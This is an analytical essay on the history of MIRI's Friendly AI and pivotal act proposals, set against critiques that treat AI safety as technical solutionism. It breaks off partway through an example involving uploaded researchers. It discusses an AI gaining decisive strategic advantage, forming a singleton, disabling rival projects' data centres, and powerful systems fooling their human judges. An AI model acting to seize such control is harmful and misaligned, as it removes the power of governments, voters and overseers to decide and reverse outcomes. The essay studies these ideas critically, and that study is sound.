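# Pivotal Act Proposals and the Charge of Technical Solutionism in Early AI Alignment

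## What a pivotal act is and what the charge of solutionism says

A pivotal act is a single action that decisively raises humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. Proponents usually imagine people taking it with the help of such an AI. In the simplest version, one team builds a safe artificial general intelligence before anyone else does and uses it to stop every other team from building an unsafe one. The idea took shape, and later got a formal definition, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) places Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the origin of AI safety as a field.

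Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the human level. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) roughly defines a system as aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend. This definition doesn't require their intentions to be good. An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates why a misaligned AGI could cause one. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing a goal nobody intended would tend to gather them at humanity's expense.

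The last term is the acute risk period, the time during which some project could build an AGI that destroys humanity. Suppose one laboratory builds an aligned AGI while a second, less cautious laboratory is a year behind. The first laboratory's success doesn't make the second's AGI safe, or those of the groups that will follow as hardware gets cheaper. The period ends only when something stops such projects from destroying humanity, which is what the pivotal act is supposed to do.

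The people who proposed pivotal acts knew that aligning one system would not solve the problem of how other laboratories and their host states behave. Societies ordinarily handle such behavior with law, treaties and inspection, but the plan uses the AGI instead. This is why the plan is suspected of solutionism, which here means treating a problem of governance as something one technical system could settle.

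### The solutionism trap

The most exact statement of the charge comes from outside AI alignment, in research on bias in software that helps make decisions about people. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps for computer scientists who try to make such software fair. The fifth, the solutionism trap, is the failure "to recognize the possibility that the best solution to a problem may not involve ...".

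Selbst and colleagues argue that a field rooted in computer science has no concept of a system without a technical intervention in it. Their running example is a score that judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Conscientious members of the field may gradually expand their model to include judges and police as well as the defendant's record. But they start from the technology and never ask whether to build the score at all. If missing court is in practice a sign of poverty, a more accurate score may be the wrong thing to work on.

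They argue that no amount of widening helps in two situations. The first is when people dispute the goal politically or the goal shifts over time, because a model has to fix a definition and "code calcifies". The second is when the social setting is too complex to model, so an approximation is as likely to make things worse as better. When the stakes are high, they advise studying the possible effects before anyone installs the technology, and in the hardest cases they call for heavy resistance to installing it.

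The solutionism trap needs some adjustment before it fits AGI. A court can do without a risk score, but AGI is itself the source of the danger, and the pivotal act plan assumes that somebody will build it whether or not the careful team does. On that assumption, one team's decision not to build AGI doesn't remove the danger. Much of the dispute is then about whether anybody could have stopped the others by ordinary political means, which is a question of fact.

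Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, had used the word more broadly in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). For him, solutionism recasts complicated social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers, and defining them this way does harm before anyone has picked a tool. He also doubted that everything solutionists want to fix is broken, since some of the slowness and ambiguity of politics serves a purpose. *Dissecting the quick fix, analysing tech-solutionist solutions* (Keydana, 2022) gives the crude example of installing air conditioning everywhere because oppressed minorities are more likely to riot when it is very hot, which leaves their grievances unaddressed.

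Morozov's charge is harder to escape than the one Selbst and colleagues make. A planner avoids their trap by honestly considering the non-technical options. On Morozov's account, the same planner could consider every option and still go wrong by having misdescribed the problem at the start. For example, "Prevent all other teams from building unsafe AGI" sounds like a task that can be finished. If the underlying problem is a lasting contest over who may build what and who inspects whom, that contest will continue after the task is done.

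Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the opposing case in his 1966 essay "Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?", which defended the "technological fix". He argued that social problems are hard because solving them means getting very many people to change their behavior, which a technical substitute often doesn't require. It is easier to build a safer car than to make everyone drive well, and easier to desalinate seawater than to persuade a region to use less water. He even counted the hydrogen bomb as a fix of sorts for war, since it deterred the great powers without making anyone more peaceable. He did not think such fixes addressed the root of social problems or expect them to replace social reform, but he saw their great merit as allowing more time for it.

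A pivotal act is much like Weinberg's examples. It requires one device that works instead of a change of heart in every laboratory and ministry, and it gains time. Weinberg's essay shows that choosing a technical substitute can be reasonable. That rules out a lazy version of the charge, which treats the choice itself as proof of a mistake. But the owner of a safer car can drive as before, while a pivotal act stops people from doing something they want to do and may have a legal right to do. Of Weinberg's examples, only the bomb comes close to doing that.

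### The charge against AI safety

Critics have brought charges of this kind against AI safety as a whole for several years. Stephen Casper's 2025 essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* uses the word "technosolutionism." He attributes the field's attachment to alignment partly to its members' training in solving well-posed technical problems, and partly to the interests of AI companies, which gain money and power if alignment is what safety requires. His main argument is that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control of the AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where "alignment" is nearly solved because reactors make power and warheads destroy cities, just as their users want, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional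 reasons.

Dobbe (2025) makes a similar argument from system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades and treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe argues that the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, confuses safety with the reliability of a component. A facial recognition system can be perfectly reliable and still be used for persecution. Weather models are often wrong, but aircraft fly safely because pilots train for sudden changes. By that standard, an AGI that does exactly what its team wants is a reliable component, and its safety depends on the team and on whoever can overrule it.

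Other critics ask who sets the terms of AI safety. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published the editorial "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science* in 2023. They argued against a narrow technical approach and for research that places the risks of AI within broader social systems, according to Lazar's summary in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are harsher. Their 2024 paper is about the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that run from transhumanism to longtermism. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they complain that researchers set out to build "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build such a system. Selbst and colleagues say designers never reach a similar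 question. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres's quarrel may really be with analytic moral philosophy and its thought experiments, but even if true, that would not settle whether anyone can or should build AGI.

Critics are still making this complaint in 2026. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats an earlier finding by Ahmed and colleagues that the community's research and policy proposals had converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) criticizes MIRI by name. MIRI argues that the only reasonable response to the risk of extinction is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann objects to this condition for ending the halt because it treats alignment as something one can solve once and for all. MIRI is still an odd target for a charge of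 solutionism, since a worldwide halt is a highly political remedy.

He argues more broadly that alignment does not "compose", meaning that well-behaved systems can form a badly behaved group, and a well-behaved group can still do harm once it interacts with institutions and changing incentives. He concedes that none of the experiments he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. His argument about institutions applies fully to a pivotal act, but his argument about groups of systems applies less, because one system is supposed to act before many rivals of its kind exist.

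A few researchers accept that the charge applies to their own work. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes a technical way to make the output of language models more diverse. It acknowledges that the proposal "risks the same solutionism trap", but defends going ahead by arguing that technology is one approach among many. This defence is harder to make for a pivotal act, which is meant to be enough to end the acute risk period.

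One commenter on Casper's essay answered the charge by denying that alignment researchers generally think alignment is sufficient, and pointed out that MIRI itself had left technical alignment for governance. The commenter compared alignment research to the invention of high-security biological laboratories. Some laboratories still handle dangerous viruses under poor precautions, but nobody concludes that inventing good precautions was a waste. Casper replied that he was judging what people work on rather than what they say they believe, and that he had no objection to alignment solutions existing. The commenter has the stronger argument about the field as a whole today. However, MIRI's later change of course is weak evidence about its earlier plans, and only the texts in which its researchers set out those plans can show what they thought of politics at the time.

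A second commenter went further, arguing that systems much more competent than people would transform the coordination problems that now look stubborn, so the institutional struggle would last a few decades at most. Casper thought the disagreement was about whether AI will become so powerful that a small regime taking over the world is inevitable or desirable. He thought this unlikely, and added that the view makes it easy to justify "some pretty harmful types of actions".

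That is nearly an argument about pivotal acts, but Casper's essay never mentions them. Neither do Großmann's paper, Lazar's summary of the *Science* editorial, or the abstract of Gebru and Torres's paper. Dobbe is arguing about a report on general-purpose models. The closest thing to the charge is a comment from inside the alignment community on the web post *Pivotal acts means something specific*. The commenter calls the concept a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. The commenter adds that the term nudges people towards heroic actions, and that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related case at length for many acts by many institutions instead of a single one.

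### Three questions for the cases

Anyone who wants to test the charge on pivotal acts therefore has to assemble it from more general criticisms. Three questions do most of the work:

1. Did the people proposing the act consider non-technical routes to the same end?
2. If they rejected those routes, was their argument good?
3. Did the system they proposed take over decisions that belong to politics?

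The first is the solutionism trap as Selbst and colleagues define it. Designers fall into it only if they never notice the nontechnical alternative, so they can easily avoid it by considering and rejecting that alternative.

Weinberg's defence treats a technological fix as a reasoned choice, which requires someone to have done the reasoning. For a pivotal act, that means comparing its chances with those of government action, so pessimism about governments is not enough. The plan has its own improbable requirements: the careful team must finish first, its AGI must be aligned, the operators must stay honest, and no state can seize the project along the way. Someone who rejects a treaty as unlikely to succeed still needs to estimate how likely the pivotal act is to succeed.

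The third question comes from Morozov, and from a point Selbst and colleagues make about contested ideas such as fairness. They argue that communities should be able to settle these ideas collectively and revise them, and that a designer who fixes one in code without a transparent process has taken a side. AGI also raises concerns about concentrated power. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites an argument by Friederich that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI may hold far more power than any present technology gives. MIRI shares some of this worry. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares texts from three camps in the AI debate, notes MIRI's warning that superintelligent AI could fall under the control of powerful states, corporations or rogue groups. Using force without a vote does not always usurp politics, as when a fire brigade breaks down a door. Whether it does depends on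 how much the act decides, for how long, and whether anyone outside the team can reverse it.

A plan can pass the first test and fail the other two. For example, a laboratory's planning document might include a long chapter on treaties and licensing. In it, the team concludes from governments' record on climate change that they are too slow, but never considers arms control or how likely the laboratory's own plan is to work. The laboratory then builds its AGI, has it disable every other large data centre in the world, and leaves its directors to decide who may own powerful computers from then on. The plan passes the first test because the team considered politics. It fails the second because they rejected politics on a selective record, without comparing it with their own plan. It fails the third even if the team happened to be right and no treaty could have worked, because that might justify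 an emergency stop but would not give the directors the authority to make the rules that follow.

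## Friendly AI as one system for the whole problem, 2000 to 2014

MIRI first planned for one AI to deal with rival AI projects and everything else, so the plan had no separate pivotal act. Yudkowsky called it Friendly AI, meaning an AI that keeps improving its own design without losing goals that are good for humanity. He set out a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in 2001. Alex_Altair's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, gives two ways AI differs from other powerful technologies: people can give it a conscience, and a Friendly AI would help them handle any later problem.

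### An institute founded to build it

In its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the purpose changed in 2007 to developing safe, self-modifying AGI and fostering a research community around it, and that in 2010 the institute added a general aim of improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. By 2013, building the AI had gone from the whole mission to a fallback. The stated purpose now put research, public awareness and advice first, then said the organization would build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary".

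Yudkowsky was blunter in a video first posted in 2011, which a commenter transcribed under the 2025 LessWrong post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. The core reasoning was "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," though the institute also wanted to draw attention to the problem and encourage others to work on it.

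In a 2013 discussion with the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei (later the head of Anthropic) and others, Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it" (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). The builder didn't have to be MIRI, but it had to be a project that had taken safety seriously from the start, since he had little hope that a set of research results could rescue a careless project at the last minute. His pessimism about civilization was a forecast based on neglect so far, and he gave no reason in that discussion to think governments couldn't be persuaded to act. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, added that the organization had spent most of its history on other things, including strategy research and community building, and that other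 groups now did those. MIRI's narrow technical focus in 2013 was therefore partly a division of labour.

The plan also risked being too slow. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls realizing in late 2002 that his early AI proposals would have killed everyone if they had worked. He concluded that he must not go ahead until he knew it was safe, however fast his rivals were moving. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that solved Friendliness before building AGI was unlikely to finish first. If Legg was right, somebody had to hold the other teams back in the meantime, and the institute had no way to do that until its own AI was running.

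### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes what the finished AI should do. Yudkowsky wrote it with some reluctance. He argued that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome, and he compared people who argue about an AI's goals to revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions. But he also thought a project could solve every technical problem and still fail by giving its AI the wrong task.

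Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the difference between what people decide and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B. An AI that gave him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to the whole of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would first build a model of each person, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain. It would then work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes to be free of that hatred and would be horrified by the killing once he was, killing Steve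 is not part of Fred's volition.

The AI would also estimate how much to trust each of these results. Yudkowsky used three rough measures: "spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the present person. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance result once somebody explained it, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

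Next, the AI would compare everybody's extrapolated wishes and look for coherence, which means strong agreement without strong opposition. A minority could prevail over a majority. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent.

The AI would act only where it found coherence, and it would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Stopping a rival AI that would kill everyone would presumably meet this lower standard, since almost nobody's volition includes extinction. Where humanity hasn't yet made up its mind,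 the AI should leave the options open. If the whole calculation became too chaotic, a young Friendly AI would leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

Many of these are constitutional questions. Counting all living humans is a rule about who gets a vote, and weighing a strong minority against a weak majority is a voting rule. The lower bar for "no" works like a veto, and the AI's ability to rewrite or replace the procedure is a power to amend. Yudkowsky tried to answer these questions without imposing his own values. In one respect he did better than the designers whom Selbst and colleagues criticize for fixing contested ideas in code, because CEV fixes no definition of a good future and lets the answer change as people change.

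But it does fix the procedure, and living people have no way to contest the result. The political process happens inside the AI, among predicted versions of the citizens. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of meddling. He thought different precautions applied to an AI. A superintelligence might well extrapolate better than a politician, but Fred couldn't check that it had, especially at longer distances of extrapolation, where by definition he wouldn't readily agree with the result. The only people with a defined role when the calculation fails are the unelected programmers.

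### Everyone, a majority or a small team

Yudkowsky's fullest early discussion of political routes is in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He wrote it in 2005, according to Timelines. The chapter sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate.

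| Kind of strategy | Who has to cooperate | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, since one defector or a small group can ruin it | Unworkable |
| Majoritarian | Most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries | Sometimes workable, given decades and luck |
| Local | One group with enough will, talent and money for a specific task | Usually the most plausible |

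He took strategies that need majority support seriously and noted that movements have changed policy. But he cautioned that histories record the ones that succeeded, and that anyone who starts a movement should expect it to take a lifetime and to depend on events outside their control. Raising a hundred million dollars is also hard, but he thought it vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

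He then asked what a majoritarian strategy would need to work on AI. The first powerful AI would have to be unable to cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs would have to be able to protect people from a few bad ones. He saw a use for legislation in that world. A law might require researchers to report publicly how they keep their systems Friendly, or penalize those whose systems do damage, and it would be enough if most researchers succeeded.

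He wasn't willing to rely on that scenario. An AI that can improve itself might go from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time. The first to do so would then decide the outcome, which he called a first-mover effect, because it could wipe out humanity if it was unfriendly and could prevent hostile AIs from arising if it was Friendly. A law that makes nine out of ten AIs safe is little use if the first one is unsafe. He also thought that a small team could build such an AI. *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the same period, includes the claim that a well-designed mind would learn from far less data than a human needs, little enough for a small group of programmers to supply at first.

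Given the first-mover effect, this is a reasonable argument, and it clears him of never having thought about regulation. It has several weaknesses, though.

The chapter's cost comparison is lopsided because it sets the price of starting the local plan, a hundred million dollars, against the completed result of the other plan, a global political change. The money doesn't buy a solution to alignment or a lead in the race. A fair comparison, which the chapter doesn't make, would weigh the chance that a funded team finishes first with a safe AI against the chance that a funded movement wins effective controls.

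The first-mover effect is also a problem for the local plan. If the first AI past the threshold decides everything, any careless team that gets there sooner ruins the careful team's work. Until the careful team wins, a single defector can defeat the plan, which is the same weakness that led Yudkowsky to dismiss unanimous strategies. He could reply that the careful team only has to reach the threshold before the defectors do, whereas a ban has to stop them all forever. That's true, but it makes the plan a race, and Legg had already explained why the careful team might lose.

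A ban needs near-universal compliance if any clever group with ordinary computers can build an AGI. It needs much less if building one takes rare chips and enormous data centres, as the leading systems now do, because a few governments could then police most of the supply. The institute expected the first situation. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was primarily a software problem, a common view at the time. However, Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that growing computing power makes it easier to build a lethal AI but does not help with building a Friendly one. On that premise, slowing the growth of computing power would have helped his own team even if a complete ban was impossible.

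He had said that a majoritarian strategy needs decades, and Yudkowsky and colleagues said in 2010 that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades. If there is any chance that those decades will be available, a strategy that takes this long should start early, alongside the technical work.

The 2010 paper also contains the institute's plainest statement on treaties. It mentions the proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, to regulate and restrict such technologies worldwide. It responds that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantage it brings would make a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce, and that the institute's primary approach has "thus" been Friendly AI. It does not say how difficult Friendly AI would be by comparison. The paper later says that society as a whole ultimately has to navigate major technological risks. It calls for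 research into international cooperation and into avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win, and cites a 2009 conference paper on arms control by co-author Carl Shulman. The institute therefore wanted the political route studied, but the paper gives only one sentence of argument for not making it the main plan.

### Bostrom's singleton and a survey of the alternatives

Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, shared many of Yudkowsky's assumptions but left more of the politics open. In a 2006 paper he had defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. An AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government could each be a singleton, because the definition doesn't depend on who holds power.

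In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and might use it to form a singleton. He compared this to the position of the United States after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons and could in theory have used them to force a world government on everyone else. Instead it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed.

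In his chapter on strategy, Bostrom then argued for collaboration among AI projects. Competitors in a close race have reason to cut back on safety, since every precaution takes time. Working together would reduce haste, make violent conflict less likely and spread the benefits more widely. He also proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This is a norm rather than an institution, and he did not work out who would enforce it against a project that was ahead. But he treated the number of projects and the relations between them as something people could change, whereas Yudkowsky in 2008 mostly took the race as given.

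Bostrom discussed CEV with some sympathy in the same book. One attraction is that people have less reason to fight for control of an AI that will serve everyone's extrapolated wishes no matter who switches it on. He also saw that somebody must first decide whose wishes count, and asked whether to include embryos, animals, the dead and people not yet born. People might fight over that decision instead.

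Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed a wider range of proposals in "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a 2013 MIRI technical report. They divided the proposals into things society could do, external constraints on an AGI, and ways of designing an AGI to be safe. The first group includes giving up the technology altogether and regulating research through measures such as review boards or even international mass surveillance. MIRI had therefore published a survey of the alternatives by the time its mission statement made building the AI a fallback. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy from the same circle, likewise lists forming a Friendly AI team as one option among others, such as methods of confining an AGI.

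One proposal in the survey, Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", is closer to a later pivotal act than Friendly AI is. It would be an AI only somewhat smarter than people, with wide powers of surveillance. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, for a limited time while humanity worked out what to do. Goertzel had been the Singularity Institute's director of research until 2010. His design left the long-term future to people, which CEV did not do in any ordinary sense, but it would have needed a worldwide system of control in the meantime.

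### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, had opposed the plan from early on. In a 2004 message he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes, such as increasing human intelligence. He expanded the case in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025), arguing that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. This answers a defense open to MIRI's supporters, that the plan was worth trying because nobody yet knew how hard alignment would be.

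He gives five reasons. The team would have staked the world on its own novel and controversial philosophy of ethics. A small group could not have found every hidden safety problem in time, so it would either have refused to launch, which made the plan pointless, or have launched recklessly. The plan would at some point have put world-altering power in a few hands. Most of the world would not have agreed to this if told about it. And the attempt predictably drew others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and made it harder for those calling for a pause to be heard.

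The second reason is the strongest. In the comments, Dai supports it with an example from cryptography. Researchers have published proofs that a system is secure, and years later somebody has shown that an assumption in the proof was wrong, even though experts had every incentive to find the flaw sooner. A small team working fast and in secret on a harder problem should expect to do worse. The plan could still have had value if the team would have held back, since research can be useful to others even when the researchers decide not to build. A commenter on the post quotes Shulman's prediction from about 2011 that a small team would be valuable partly because it could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe, and thinks this is roughly what happened.

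The third and fourth reasons bear most directly on politics, and neither appears in the 2004 passage that Dai quotes. His alternative then was also largely technical. A later version proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, while trying to delay all significant AI efforts until they had grown up. Yudkowsky had considered human enhancement too. The same commenter quotes him as saying that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer, and that he might switch jobs if a better technique appeared. Both men were mostly comparing technologies, and Dai's version included regulation only to gain time for human enhancement.

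Another commenter, who called his reply one-quarter devil's advocate, said that Dai had listed the faults of a plan everybody already knew to be bad, and that the case for it had always been that the other plans were worse. He thought an international AI project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be better procedurally, but he expected it to share the first four faults and probably end worse. He disputed the fifth fault because Legg had first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky, and had met the investor Peter Thiel through him, as a result of Yudkowsky talking about AI, not trying to build it. The commenter seems right on this point, especially since Dai's own advice in 2004 had been to talk about the dangers more. His demand for a comparison is also fair, but it applies equally to the institute, which had dismissed a treaty as hard to enforce without comparing it with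 anything.

Commenters in the thread also argued over Dai's original description of MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that in roughly a decade of spending time with MIRI's researchers he had mostly seen them working on alignment, building a research field and trying to improve decision-makers' judgment. He saw an enormous difference between planning to seize the world and saying what somebody legitimate should do if they were going to build a powerful AI anyway. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, replied that MIRI had at least encouraged others to think about using aligned AI in this way, though part of her evidence concerned the more limited AGI of its later plans. Dai changed the wording to "world-altering" and added a 2013 remark by Muehlhauser that Yudkowsky usually spoke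 of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating the Friendly AI.

"Take over the world" is misleading if it suggests that the programmers wanted to rule, because CEV was an elaborate attempt to stop them from doing so. Habryka's recollections begin after the period Dai was describing. The tax filings and the 2011 video are better evidence for that period, and they show that the organization intended to build the AI itself. That AI would have affected everyone, and no government could have refused it. Even if everybody benefited, governments and voters would have lost their say, so it would still have been a takeover in the sense that matters to them.

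Nobody in the early texts explains how outsiders would have authorized the launch. One of Dai's critics in the thread said he would want such a plan carried out if the team had a real solution, had checked everything several times and had followed "a sane and moral process to work out governance". Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had written it down. The critic answered that concentrated power and the world's distrust were very serious concerns, but that he might well tell the team to go ahead anyway, depending on the situation.

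## The limited AGI of MIRI's plans, 2015 to 2020

Friendly AI required its makers to succeed on the first attempt at building a machine that would keep shaping the future according to its own interpretation of what humanity wants. In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI turned to a more limited machine that would carry out one task, the pivotal act, when told to and then stop.

### From a sovereign to a task AGI

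Yudkowsky published much of his thinking from these years on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with bounded effort and resources. An order to paint one car pink qualifies, but one to make the world as pink as possible doesn't, because there would always be more to paint. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had called an AI that follows orders a "genie" and one that pursues long-term goals on its own a "sovereign". An AI running coherent extrapolated volition would be a sovereign.

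A genie might be easier to align for several reasons. It can stop and ask its users what they meant. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its work ends. Its makers have to explain only one job, and curing cancer without killing the patients is probably easier to explain than everything people value. Yudkowsky still didn't expect the problem to be easy. According to the Arbital page, building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

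Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the extra safety justified its drawbacks. A genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision, which he thought would quickly become impractical, especially once people needed advice from other AI systems. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would tell it to do, and he expected most of its wrong predictions to be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that getting a burrito from a cautious AI is plausibly much easier than having the AI predict what people would think of the long-term effects of burrito-making on society. He gave more than a 50 percent chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie. But he also gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. If so, going from a genie to a sovereign would add only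 1 percent to the difficulty, and MIRI gained almost no safety from its more modest aim.

An early draft of the page, preserved in the edit history on LessWrong, mentions the worry that the lower difficulty "might be merely illusory". The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later gave a reason for thinking so in a comment on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). She argued that what an agent wants is a natural concept and probably has a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not a natural concept because "undesirable side effects" leaves so much unspecified. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has a description of human wants that could be given to the machine. Developers would have to extract one using data from AIs still weak enough to be safe, and rely on human judges whom a stronger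 AI could fool. He thought it would be far easier to train an AI to accept limits and correction.

Whoever is right about the engineering, the change also moved power from the machine to its operators. The Arbital page calls this moral hazard. The builders of a sovereign are tempted mainly during development, before they have any special power, but the users of a task AGI are tempted for as long as they use it. CEV was supposed to make it matter little who switched the machine on, but this matters a great deal with a task AGI, since the same system that can stop a dangerous project can also ruin a competitor or a government. The new plan no longer relied on a machine to settle constitutional questions for everyone, but it raised the older problem of controlling people who have a powerful weapon, and the page suggests no check on them.

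It isn't clear when MIRI changed its plan. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* tentatively dates a deliberate switch to around 2016. In the commenter's account, the new AI would do just enough science and engineering to stabilize the world, and then a team of people, probably running as computer simulations, would solve the full problem of Friendliness. Another reader complained that MIRI had never explained the switch, and noted that Wei Dai had said the same. The complaint is a little unfair, because the Arbital page explains why a task AGI might be easier to align, though not what persuaded MIRI that the original plan was out of reach.

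### A guarded definition

A task AGI is useful only if there is a task worth giving it. Arbital's *Pivotal act* therefore asks which act would be enough while allowing developers to build a much safer AI that does little else. Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it are both safe, but neither can do anything about a rival's AGI.

The page defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Very little matters for that long except whether humanity survives and who or what controls the future. In the first version, from 2015, "pivotal" also covered disasters, so an AI wiping out humanity was a pivotal event. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's public communication, found this confusing, because people who asked how hard pivotal acts were had only the good ones in mind, and he thought destroying the world was drastically easier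 than saving it. He revised the page in November 2021 with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then, a pivotal act has meant a good event that "upsets the gameboard" by securing a win or making one much more likely, and the bad events have been called existential catastrophes.

Yudkowsky called the term "guarded" because he expected people to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher knows how to write a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment, but not how to make a superhuman machine safe. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to have an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but unemployment among truck drivers is one small influence among thousands on relations between countries. Guarding the term is meant to stop the researcher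 from using the importance of preventing extinction to justify a paper that has almost nothing to do with it.

He illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, such as voice assistants and chess programs. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and dealing continues until an ace appears. If the deck is well shuffled, the chance that the first ace is red equals the share of red aces among the aces, however many ordinary cards there are. With one red ace and nine black ones, the chance is 10 percent. An act that turns eight of the black aces red is pivotal because it raises the chance to 90 percent. An act that raises the chance from 50 to 51 percent is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Dealing the cards 1 percent more slowly isn't pivotal either, since the same ace comes up a little later.

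### Fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed

The page's most detailed example of a pivotal act uses "uploads", which are computer simulations of particular human brains that think as those people would. It begins with a task AGI that doesn't model human minds in any detail but can design molecular-scale machines. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run the uploads at 10,000 times normal speed.

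In one calendar month, each of the fifty researchers experiences 10,000 months, or about 833 years, so a single researcher could think about a problem for a century in less than four days of outside time. Together, the fifty have about 41,700 researcher-years to work on alignment in the time a rival laboratory has one month.

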